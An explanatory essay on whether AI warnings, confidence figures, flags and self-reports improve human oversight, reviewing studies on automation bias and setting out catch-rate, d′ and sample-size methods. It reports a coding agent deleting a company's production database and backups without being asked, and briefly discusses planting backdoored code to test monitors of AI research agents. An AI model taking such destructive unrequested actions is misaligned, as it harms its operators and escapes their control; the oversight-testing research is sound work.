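# Whether AI Admissions of Fallibility Help or Harm Human Oversight

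## What an AI admits, and what its overseer has to do

AI systems make mistakes, and many come with warnings that they may be wrong. A chatbot displays a note that it can make errors, a diagnostic tool shows a confidence percentage beside its verdict, and a coding agent finishes by listing the tests it didn't run. An *admission of fallibility* is anything an AI system says or shows that tells people it may be wrong or has been wrong. *Human oversight* is people noticing, checking, correcting and reporting an AI system's errors. Anyone who designs such a system has to decide what it will say about its own mistakes. Admissions may fail to keep the people overseeing it alert, though that is the obvious hope.

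For example, a teacher reviewing an AI grader's marks might see that it gave a pupil's exercise 5 out of 10 and added, "I may have got this one wrong." She has sixty more exercises to get through. The admission might prompt her to reread the pupil's answers. It might also lead her to accept the mark and move on, because it seems like something a careful grader would write, and a careful grader needs less watching.

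### Five forms of admission

The grader could have admitted its fallibility in other ways. These differ in when the teacher sees the admission and how much she can learn from it about the mark she is looking at.

| Form | When it comes | What it tells the teacher about this mark | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Before or beside every answer | Nothing specific | "AI can make mistakes." |
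| Expressed uncertainty | With the answer | How likely the mark is to be right | "I am about 60% sure of this mark." |
| Marked passages | With the answer | Which part of the marking is doubtful | A highlight over the fourth item |
| Self-report | After the task | What the grader did wrong or left undone | "I could not read the last line and gave it no points." |
| Apology or correction | After an error | That the mark was wrong and, with a correction, what it should be | "Sorry, this should have been an 8." |

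A general warning is the same for every answer, so it can't help the teacher tell a wrong mark from a right one. It can only change how carefully she checks everything. Expressed uncertainty and flagged passages vary with the answer, so they can direct her attention, but only if the system is less sure where it is more often wrong, which isn't guaranteed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a review of the research, described the language models of its time as unable to produce reliable estimates of their own uncertainty.

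The timing of an admission matters as much as its content. A teacher who reads a self-report can still change the mark, but in other work an admission can come too late to act on. In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, when asked to explain, gave a full confession, writing that it had guessed instead of verifying, had acted without being asked, and had not understood what it was doing. By then an overseer could no longer stop the deletion. Live Science adds that such text comes from patterns in the training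 data and the conversation, without real understanding of the consequences, so a frank confession is not necessarily accurate.

### Four steps of oversight

An admission helps only if it changes what the teacher does. She has to notice that a mark may be wrong, check it against the pupil's answers, correct it if it is wrong, and report the error to someone who can fix the grader or warn other teachers. People, including experts, fall short at each of these steps.

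The best recent evidence on whether overseers notice an AI failing comes from medicine. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave 48 physicians an AI that classified heart sounds and made it steadily less reliable. The physicians' diagnoses got worse too, even when they had to commit to their own classification first, and even when they were more accurate than the AI. Their confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the AI. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the study, reports that as the AI's reliability dropped in stages from 90% to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had deteriorated, while 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly.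 Some may have noticed and kept quiet until asked, though the question could also have suggested the idea to them. The study used a laboratory task, more than a third of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most real systems do.

People skip even simple checks. A lawyer can look up whether a precedent exists, but Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a database of more than 1,400 cases from the past three years in which courts dealt with AI errors, many of them in lawyers' filings, with about 350 to 400 new decisions a quarter. After learning that a filing cited an invented precedent, one Alabama attorney promised that it would not happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. The database doesn't show how many lawyers did check, because it leaves out filings without errors.

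To correct an AI's error, an overseer has to overrule the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms beside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. On those twelve, the share of correct ratings among inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

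Reviewers should not simply overrule the AI more often, because a reviewer who rejects every answer catches all the errors but also rejects everything that was correct. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore calls for measuring both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. The catch rate (the share of wrong answers that a person rejects or corrects) needs to be paired with a measure of discrimination, or how well the person tells wrong answers from right ones.

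A teacher who corrects a mark without telling anyone helps one pupil, but the grader keeps making the same error with the rest. Whether she reports the error depends partly on *psychological safety*, a term from research on human teams for the shared belief that nobody will punish or humiliate a member for raising problems or admitting mistakes. She may say nothing if the school has just spent a lot of money on the grader and the head is proud of it.

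*Overreliance* is accepting an AI answer that is wrong. *Automation bias*, which contributes to it, is the tendency to lean too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how this bias leads people in fields such as aviation to act on a system's wrong advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* found that definitions of overreliance mostly agree that it is unintentional and results from a mismatch between what users expect of a system and what the system can do. The opposite failure, *underreliance*, is rejecting good help. An admission of fallibility is meant to correct the mismatch by lowering users' expectations to the right level, but it can lower them too little or too much.

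### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that people are more alert to an AI's mistakes when it admits it can make them. A teacher who reads "I may have got this one wrong" has a reason to check the grade, and she finds it easier to disagree with a grader that has already admitted doubt. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of tools that help people judge AI answers, cites earlier research that supports this, in which first-person hedges lowered users' trust in the AI and raised their accuracy.

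The rival prediction is that an AI that admits its limits seems honest and careful, so people become less watchful. *UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (2025) reports interviews that suggest how this could happen. The interviews concerned an AI tool that let users see sources, double-check an answer and compare versions. One participant felt that ordinary AI tools seemed not to care whether their information was true, while this one seemed more responsible because it appeared to acknowledge that it could err. Another took the mere presence of the checking functions as a sign of concern for reliability, and trusted the tool more because of it. But there were only a handful of interviews, and participants spoke of trust, which doesn't show that they checked less. The tool also gave them real ways to verify its answers, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved.

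The effect of an admission depends heavily on what the reader takes it to be about. If the teacher reads it as information about this mark, she checks the mark. If she reads it as evidence of the grader's general trustworthiness, she may accept the mark without checking. She can also do both in one sitting, checking the item the grader highlighted and skipping the four it did not, on the assumption that it would have flagged any errors there. This works well only if the errors are in the highlighted items. A drop in trust, which many surveys measure, is therefore weak evidence of how closely people check a system's work, since they can think poorly of it and still defer to it.

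### The Greek grading experiment

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, caught experts doing something close to this. In a preregistered experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus*, 1,339 working teachers across Greece each saw one pupil's exercise, matched to their subject, with a list that stated for each of five elements of the answer whether it was right or wrong. Next to it stood a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always incorrect. Chance decided whether the mark carried the label of a human colleague or of an AI grader. Chance also decided the direction of the error. In the harsh version four elements were right, so that the fair mark was 8; in the lenient version only one was right, and the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave a mark of their own, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

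grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 alone would have a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully a gap of 0.

Teachers left more of an unfairly low mark uncorrected when they believed that a machine had given it. The average gap was 1.386 points under the human label and 1.586 under the AI label, a raw difference of about 14%. The study's headline figure is 22%, which comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers, their subjects and their counties and estimates the effect of the AI label at 0.302 points.

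When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. The gap was 1.942 points under the human label and 1.818 under the AI label. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.63 to +0.41 points, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, an analysis of both versions together found that the label mattered more when the error was harsh. Under either label, the teachers ended up further from the fair mark when the error was lenient than when it was harsh.

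Because the teachers had a list of right and wrong elements, they had little left to notice or check themselves. They still held back from making corrections. Real marking is less clear-cut and more hurried, and Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that this could make teachers rely on the machine more or prompt them to think for themselves.

The teachers accepted the AI's harsh grading mistakes even though, on average, they disliked the idea of AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and they rated its ethical acceptability at −1.33. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. That is a fair description of the group, but the averages don't show whether the teachers who distrusted AI were the same ones who deferred to it. The effect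 was clearest among younger, more highly educated and more technologically confident teachers, though the differences between subgroups are uncertain. Attitudes do seem to have mattered in an image-classification study described by Scientific American. People who felt positively about AI did worse than sceptics when they believed that their guidance, which was right only half the time, came from an AI.

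To explain the effect, the researchers asked the teachers to rate the original grader after the task. In their analysis, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for about 47% (they estimated the two separately, so the shares overlap). On their reading, teachers let a harsh mark stand when the AI seemed competent and answerable for its decisions. This bears on both of the rival predictions, because an AI that admits mistakes might seem less competent, which would encourage correction, and more answerable, which would discourage it. However, the evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The teachers gave their ratings after grading, and in both versions they rated the AI's ability below the human's, which fits poorly with the idea that they deferred to it for its competence.

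The AI grader in this experiment did not admit it could be wrong, so the result shows the problem an admission would have to solve, but not whether an admission could solve it. Megalokonomou goes further in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, arguing that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough. She may well be right, but no teacher in the experiment received such a warning.

### What European law expects of overseers

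The European Union's AI Act still relies on human reviewers. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may over-rely on the system, a tendency the Article calls automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

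As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply, because an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 gave businesses more time (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, identifies difficulties in enforcing the awareness requirement and criticizes the Act for focusing on providers and doing too little about design and context as causes of the bias. Article 14 does not prescribe any particular wording or display for keeping reviewers aware, and a fixed warning on the screen is the cheapest way to try to do so.

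## Measuring whether people catch more of the AI's mistakes

Suppose a school adds the line "AI can make mistakes" to its grading tool and wants to know whether its teachers now catch more of the tool's wrong marks. It could ask the teachers how much they trust the tool, count how often they change its marks, or check whether the final marks have become more accurate. All three measures can change as the school hopes while the teachers catch no more errors than before, or fewer.

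### What trust, agreement and accuracy leave out

Trust ratings measure an attitude, not whether people catch errors. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on automation and found that the correlation across people between trusting a machine and depending on it was quite low on average. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, this is partly because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A warning can therefore lower people's trust ratings without changing their behavior.

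The agreement rate, or how often people accept the AI's answers, measures behaviour but doesn't show whether people catch more mistakes. If teachers accept fewer marks after a warning, they could be rejecting more wrong marks, more right marks or both. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people handle AI errors and found that nearly all recorded whether people relied on the answer, but few measured whether they had doubted or checked it. Someone may doubt an answer and still use it, or reject it without having found anything wrong.

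If an AI is usually right, people can raise their overall accuracy just by following it more often, even if they catch no more of its mistakes. Overall accuracy is still the most tempting of the three measures, because the school ultimately wants accurate marks. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. It used ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, to compare two ways of using an AI. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, the person and the AI judge independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree.

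The tie-breaking method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. Yet it caught fewer of the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than people who had seen the advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time and the second person sided with it more often in those cases. An organisation might reasonably prefer this method, but its higher accuracy does not mean that people were catching more of the AI's errors.

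### Catch rate, false challenge rate, d′ and criterion

To find out whether people catch more errors, researchers have to look at the AI's wrong answers and its right answers separately. That gives two basic figures:

catch rate = wrong answers the person rejects or corrects ÷ all wrong answers

false challenge rate = right answers the person rejects ÷ all right answers

A teacher who rereads an exercise and then keeps a correct mark has reached the right decision. A test should record the time she spent rereading, but it should not count the reread as a false challenge.

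Neither figure means much alone, since someone who rejects everything scores 100% on both. *Signal detection theory*, a method that psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates in a way that separates skill from suspicion. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI, with the AI's bad outputs as the signal. The standard formulas, which also appear in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, are:

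d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false challenge rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false challenge rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. *Discrimination*, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a person tells wrong answers from right ones. It is zero for someone who rejects both equally often. The *criterion* measures how readily a person rejects answers in general, whether right or wrong. A lower criterion means the person rejects more readily.

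If a person catches four wrong answers out of four, her catch rate is 100% and z is infinite. The usual fix is to add a half to the number caught and one to the total, which turns four out of four into 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. The result is still rough with so few errors, so it is better to estimate d′ over several sets of answers.

### A hundred answers, twenty of them wrong

A made-up example shows the difference between discrimination and criterion. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and people review them in one of three versions. In the first, the AI doesn't mention that it could be wrong. In the second, it adds "I may be wrong" to every answer. In the third, it flags particular answers as doubtful and is usually right to do so.

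| | No admission | Hedge on every answer | Informative flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 20) | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Right answers rejected (of 80) | 16 | 30 | 12 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| False challenge rate | 20% | 37.5% | 15% |
| d′ | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.56 |
| Criterion | 0.42 | −0.10 | 0.26 |
| Answers accepted (of 100) | 74 | 56 | 74 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 64 | 82 |

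The hedge and the flags produce the same catch rate, so measuring only that would show no difference between them. But the hedge only makes people readier to reject answers. They catch four more errors and make fourteen more false challenges, and their d′ is the same as without any admission. The flags make people better at telling which answers are wrong, raising d′ from 0.84 to 1.56. If someone were given a right answer and a wrong one and asked which was wrong, she would choose correctly about 72% of the time with the lower d′ and about 87% with the higher one.

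The bottom two rows show how the cruder measures mislead. People accept 74 answers both with no admission and with informative flags, so the agreement rate does not reflect the improvement. Someone who accepts all 100 answers unread makes 80 correct decisions, more than the reviewers who saw no admission and did some checking.

The hedge isn't necessarily useless. Whether it is worth having depends on the stakes: in this example it pays if missing an error costs more than three and a half times as much as rejecting a right answer. That may well be true of a cancer diagnosis and is probably false of a spelling suggestion. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* includes a formula for the best criterion, which in simplified form is:

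β = (share of right answers ÷ share of wrong answers) × (cost of a false challenge ÷ cost of a missed error)

A reviewer should reject an answer when what she has noticed about it is at least β times as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, β is 4 if missing an error is as bad as rejecting a right answer. A reviewer with a d′ of 0.84 would do best to reject almost nothing, and would catch only about 11% of the errors. If missing an error is ten times as bad, β falls to 0.4, and she should reject far more answers, catching 93% of the errors but also rejecting about 75% of the right answers. Neither policy would suit a hospital, and moving the criterion can't do much for reviewers who discriminate this poorly between right and wrong answers.

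The starting figures in the example are close to what people do in experiments. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with the AI rejected its advice 80% of the time when it was wrong, but also 66% of the time when it was right. Together, these rates give a d′ of only about 0.43. They leave out cases where the person had made the same mistake as the AI and so didn't disagree with it. If people always keep an answer that the AI agrees with, the published averages imply a catch rate of about 45% and a false challenge rate of about 18% across all answers.

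A real intervention can also have the same effect as the constructed hedge. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bo and colleagues gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic problems and numerical estimates. Some people saw a disclaimer, some saw highlights on uncertain words, and others saw advice that only implied the answer. Each intervention reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but in general they did not make people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

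### When flagging some errors helps

Flags raise d′ only if the AI can distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this ability *metacognitive sensitivity* and uses a signal detection model to show that, in some settings, a person makes better decisions with a less accurate AI that has high metacognitive sensitivity than with a more accurate AI that has low sensitivity. Metacognitive sensitivity differs from calibration. An AI that attaches "80% sure" to every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help anyone find the errors.

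No AI flags all of its errors, and people may check the unflagged answers less carefully than they would have done with no flags at all. Whether the flags help overall depends on four numbers. Let *s* be the share of errors that the AI flags, *c_f* the catch rate for flagged errors, *c_u* the catch rate for unflagged errors, and *c_0* the catch rate when there are no flags. With flags, the overall catch rate is:

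s × c_f + (1 − s) × c_u

The flags help if this is larger than c_0. Since c_0 is the same as s × c_0 + (1 − s) × c_0, the condition can be rearranged as:

s × (c_f − c_0) > (1 − s) × (c_0 − c_u)

The left side is the gain on flagged errors, and the right side is the loss on unflagged ones. If people keep checking unflagged answers as carefully as before, the right side is zero and any flag people act on is an improvement.

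Suppose people catch 50% of an AI's errors without flags. If the AI flags 60% of its errors, and people catch 90% of those but only 30% of the rest, the overall catch rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%, so the flags help. Now suppose a weaker system flags only 30% of its errors, and people catch 70% of those and 30% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, which is lower than the 50% people catch without flags.

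In the harmful case, people catch 70% of flagged errors, compared with 50% of all errors before flagging, so a company that tested only flagged errors would report a success. The company also needs to measure what share of errors the AI flags. People catch more errors overall only if that share exceeds (c_0 − c_u) ÷ (c_f − c_u), where c_0 is the catch rate before flagging, and c_f and c_u are the catch rates for flagged and unflagged errors. This break-even share is a third in the first case and a half in the second.

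The condition doesn't account for the right answers that the AI will also flag, which add false challenges. The flags in the table could come from an AI that flags two thirds of its errors and 10% of its right answers. If people reject 90% of the flagged errors and 30% of the unflagged ones, they catch 70% of all errors. If they also reject 60% of the flagged right answers and 10% of the unflagged ones, the false challenge rate is 15%. An AI that flagged answers less selectively could reach the same catch rate but tire out the people checking its work.

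The condition also counts every error equally. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, flags that help a pharmacist catch twenty misspelt names but distract them from one wrong dose make oversight worse, even if the catch rate rises.

### People who answer what they know and defer on the rest

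A reviewer may be able to correct an AI only on questions she could have answered herself. This matters for *scalable oversight*, the search for ways people can check AI systems that are more capable than they are. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, revisits an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people who talked through hard questions with a language model answered them better than either the people or the model alone. This looks like evidence that people were finding the model's mistakes.

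Recchia and colleagues suggest a less encouraging explanation for part of the gain, based on transcripts of the conversations. Participants may have given their own answer if they knew it and gone with the model otherwise. On a test of factual knowledge, people did best when they did not question the model at all. Conversations that ended in a right answer took 4.5 turns on average, against 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one.

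A constructed example shows how far that strategy can go. A person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the other 60, so alone she gets about 55 right. The model gets 75 right, with its errors spread evenly. If she uses her own answer where she has one and the model's everywhere else, she gets 40 + 45 = 85, more than either gets alone. She has corrected 10 of the model's 25 errors, all on questions she could already answer. If a later model makes only 10 errors, all on questions she can't answer, she scores 90, the same as the model alone, and her catch rate is zero.

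The evidence that Bowman's participants did this is indirect. Harder questions could have produced both longer conversations and more wrong answers, whatever strategy people followed. But a second task in the same experiment fits the explanation. Participants answered questions about a story they had no time to read in full, so they could hardly rely on what they already knew. On this task, conversation length had no significant relationship with accuracy.

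Recchia and colleagues also ran their own experiments. In the main one, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language). They estimated how likely each option was to be correct, then saw an answer from a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. Half the freelancers also saw the model's suggestions for how to check its answer. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online, without generative AI, and gave a final judgement.

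The people with the suggestions got 73% right and the people without them got 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Anyone who accepted every answer without reading it would have got 75%. In a smaller preliminary experiment with an older model, people who could chat freely with the model got 69%, while the model alone got 75%.

The main experiment also illustrates how little an accuracy score reveals about how well a person oversees the AI. Twelve of the 48 answers were wrong. A person could score 74% by missing all twelve and rejecting almost none of the right answers, or by catching six and rejecting about 18% of the right answers.

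The confidence ratings are more informative, and rather worrying. After 20 minutes of research to verify the AI's answer, participants were on average more confident in it than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But many participants took finding no evidence against the AI's answer as support for it. One wrote of a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

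The participants were laypeople working on specialised subjects, and experts might do much better. The experiment also doesn't show whether admissions of fallibility help, because every participant received the same general warning that the AI's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It does show that a test should include questions that people can't answer unaided, and that it should compare their results with those of someone who accepts every AI answer.

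### Running the test

A sound test needs answers that the researchers know are wrong but the reviewers don't, and researchers usually get them by planting errors. American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator already knows. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for companies that use AI agents to do AI research. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' work and measure the share that got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind on the human reviewers. The flaws need to be spread through all of the work because dedicated safety reviewers at these companies see less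 than 0.01% of what the agents do, so reviewers could catch most of the flaws in the work they see while most flaws overall never reach them.

The planted errors should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. The best system found 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. Litvak did not measure false positives, so the best system could have found its 71 errors by telling errors from sound statements or by objecting to nearly everything. To distinguish the two, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors.

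The share of wrong answers in a test should be close to what people meet in real work. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on checking identity documents, changing the proportion of mismatched faces shifted people's criterion but did not significantly change their d′. If half the answers in a test are wrong, people will probably reject answers more readily than they would at work.

Planting errors has become harder with newer models. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, got OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to give a false medical answer by instructing it to mislead the user. For the work-sample test behind *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 model was told to state a falsehood and refused in all five runs, so the developers used code to insert the errors after the model had replied.

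That solution works for testing a general warning but not for testing flags or confidence percentages, because the model produced those before the error existed. To test flags and percentages, researchers need errors the AI made itself, on questions the researchers already know the answers to, like the twelve wrong answers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

A study also needs a randomly assigned control group that sees the same answers, with the same errors, but no admission. Using the same errors is especially important for flags, because an AI may mostly flag errors that people would have caught anyway. A high catch rate for flagged errors would then be little evidence that the flags helped.

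The test should log which sources people open, how long they spend and what they change while they work. Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording attempts to check separately from successful checks, because an admission that prompts no checking and one that prompts failed checking call for different remedies. They describe a study in which Liu and colleagues logged 77 people working with a language model whose responses contained planted misinformation. The people who overrelied on the model tended to paste in whole paragraphs, skip the initial reading, and accept misinformation even after hesitating over it, a hesitation that a final score would not have shown.

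The test has to last long enough for people to get used to the admission, which may have some effect on the first ten answers and none by the hundredth. Suppose people who see the admission catch 70% of mistakes in the first quarter of a session and 50% in the rest, while people who don't see it catch 50% throughout. The benefit ends after the first quarter, but the first group's 55% average could be mistaken for a small lasting improvement. Researchers should therefore compare catch rates on early and late answers, ideally over days or weeks.

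Finally, people need a way to report errors. Researchers should count these reports before asking any questions, because many of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment mentioned the AI's decline only when asked. The count should include mistaken reports, for the same reason that a catch rate needs a false challenge rate.

A test in a real workplace can do harm if someone acts on a planted error. Hunter and colleagues advise organisations to assess that risk beforehand, make sure they can stop the test in time, and debrief people afterwards so that they don't start rejecting good advice. For work such as nuclear command and control, they would allow such tests only in a training environment. People who suspect a test also tend to behave differently, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that planted flaws probably make detection look better than it is. The difference in catch rates between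 two groups is probably more trustworthy than either group's rate, as long as both groups are equally suspicious that they are being tested.

### How many people it takes

Tests of admissions need to be larger than they might seem, because only the wrong answers count towards the catch rate. Suppose that researchers want to detect a rise from 50% to 60%. By convention they accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and they want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of judgements of wrong answers that they need in each group is roughly:

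n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 is a reasonable target.

This assumes that the judgements are independent, as they would be if each person judged a single wrong answer. In practice each person judges several, and a careful person tends to be careful with all of them. The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike one person's judgements are. If it is 0.2 and each person judges four wrong answers, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.6. Each group then needs about 620 judgements, or 155 people. If one answer in five is wrong, each person has to review 20 answers to judge four wrong ones. A test with three groups, like the one in the table, needs about 465 people.

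Giving each person more wrong answers to judge reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point. With eight wrong answers each, a study needs about 116 people per group, and it always needs at least about 78, however many answers they judge. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes roughly four times as many judgements as detecting a rise to 60%, so a small study that finds no effect from a warning may have been too small to detect one.

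The number of different errors matters too. In the statistical model that Recchia and colleagues fitted to their results, questions varied about three times as much as people did. If 155 people all judge the same four errors, the researchers will learn a good deal about those errors but little about others. They would do better to draw each person's errors from a large pool. Even the 48 questions in Recchia and colleagues' experiment included only twelve wrong answers, a narrow sample of the ways an AI can be wrong.

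## General warnings that the AI can be wrong

It is unclear whether warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" help people catch more errors. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and least consistent effects in the studies they reviewed. Two results from 2026 illustrate this. In one, medical students behaved the same with or without a warning. In the other, a warning cut the share of wrong advice that people followed from about 30% to 17%, but it made hardly any difference when the researchers repeated the test.

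### Medical students and "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. The students chose a diagnosis, then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other one. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." All the students could then change their diagnosis.

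The students switched to ChatGPT's diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% of the time with it. The odds ratio (the odds of switching with the notice divided by the odds without it) was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. From a baseline of 15.3%, that interval corresponds to switching rates of roughly 8% to 32% with the notice. So the trial found no sign of an effect, but it can't rule out a fairly large one in either direction.

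The trial also couldn't show whether the notice helped students catch errors, because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses. Neither diagnosis was a mistake, so whether a student kept or switched her first answer didn't show whether she could spot one.

Kıyak and colleagues think the notice failed because the students already gave ChatGPT's advice too little weight for a warning to reduce it further. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), the students averaged 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research on advice. The notice may have made students slightly more likely to explain why they disagreed with the AI. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice gave an explanation, compared with 51% of those who didn't, a difference just short of statistical significance.

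### Three experiments with a biased AI

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, used a task in which people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves. Participants played clinicians looking for a made-up disease in images of tissue. The diagnosis depended on whether most of the cells in the image were dark or light. The AI's diagnosis appeared above each image and was right for 50 of the 60. The ten images it got wrong all had the same fairly close split of 60% to 40%. Everyone had first passed a practice round on the same kinds of image.

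| Experiment | What people read about the AI beforehand | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI can help to reduce human error | 30% |
| | The same, plus a warning that AI can be biased and wrong | 17% |
| 3 (243 people online) | AI can help to reduce human error | 35% |
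| | The same, plus the warning | 32% |
| | The same, plus the warning, but with no AI advice | 4% (errors on the same images) |

The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the AI. One version's errors were false alarms, and people followed 35% of them without the warning and 15% with it. The other version's errors were missed cases, and people followed 24% of them without the warning and 19% with it. The difference between the two versions could be due to chance.

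The warning in the second experiment made people better at telling good advice from bad, not just more willing to reject advice. On equally hard images where the AI was right, people made errors about 6% of the time with or without the warning. However, the unwarned group had read a sentence praising AI with nothing to balance it, so the warning may only have cancelled the effect of that praise.

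The third experiment used the same warning and nearly the same procedure, but the difference shrank to three percentage points and was not statistically significant. People who saw the warning in the third experiment followed slightly more wrong advice than people who didn't see it in the second. Across both experiments, people followed about 24% of the wrong advice with the warning and 32% without it. If a school's AI grader got 200 of every 1,000 marks wrong, and teachers behaved like these participants, a warning with that effect would reduce the number of pupils left with a wrong mark from 64 to 48.

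People without AI advice misclassified only 4% of the images on which the AI was wrong, against 32% for people who had the AI and the warning. Having the AI also made people less accurate over all 60 images. People with the AI made errors about 6% of the time, whether or not they had read the warning, against about 3% for people working alone. The AI alone would have made errors 17% of the time, so its users did correct most of its mistakes.

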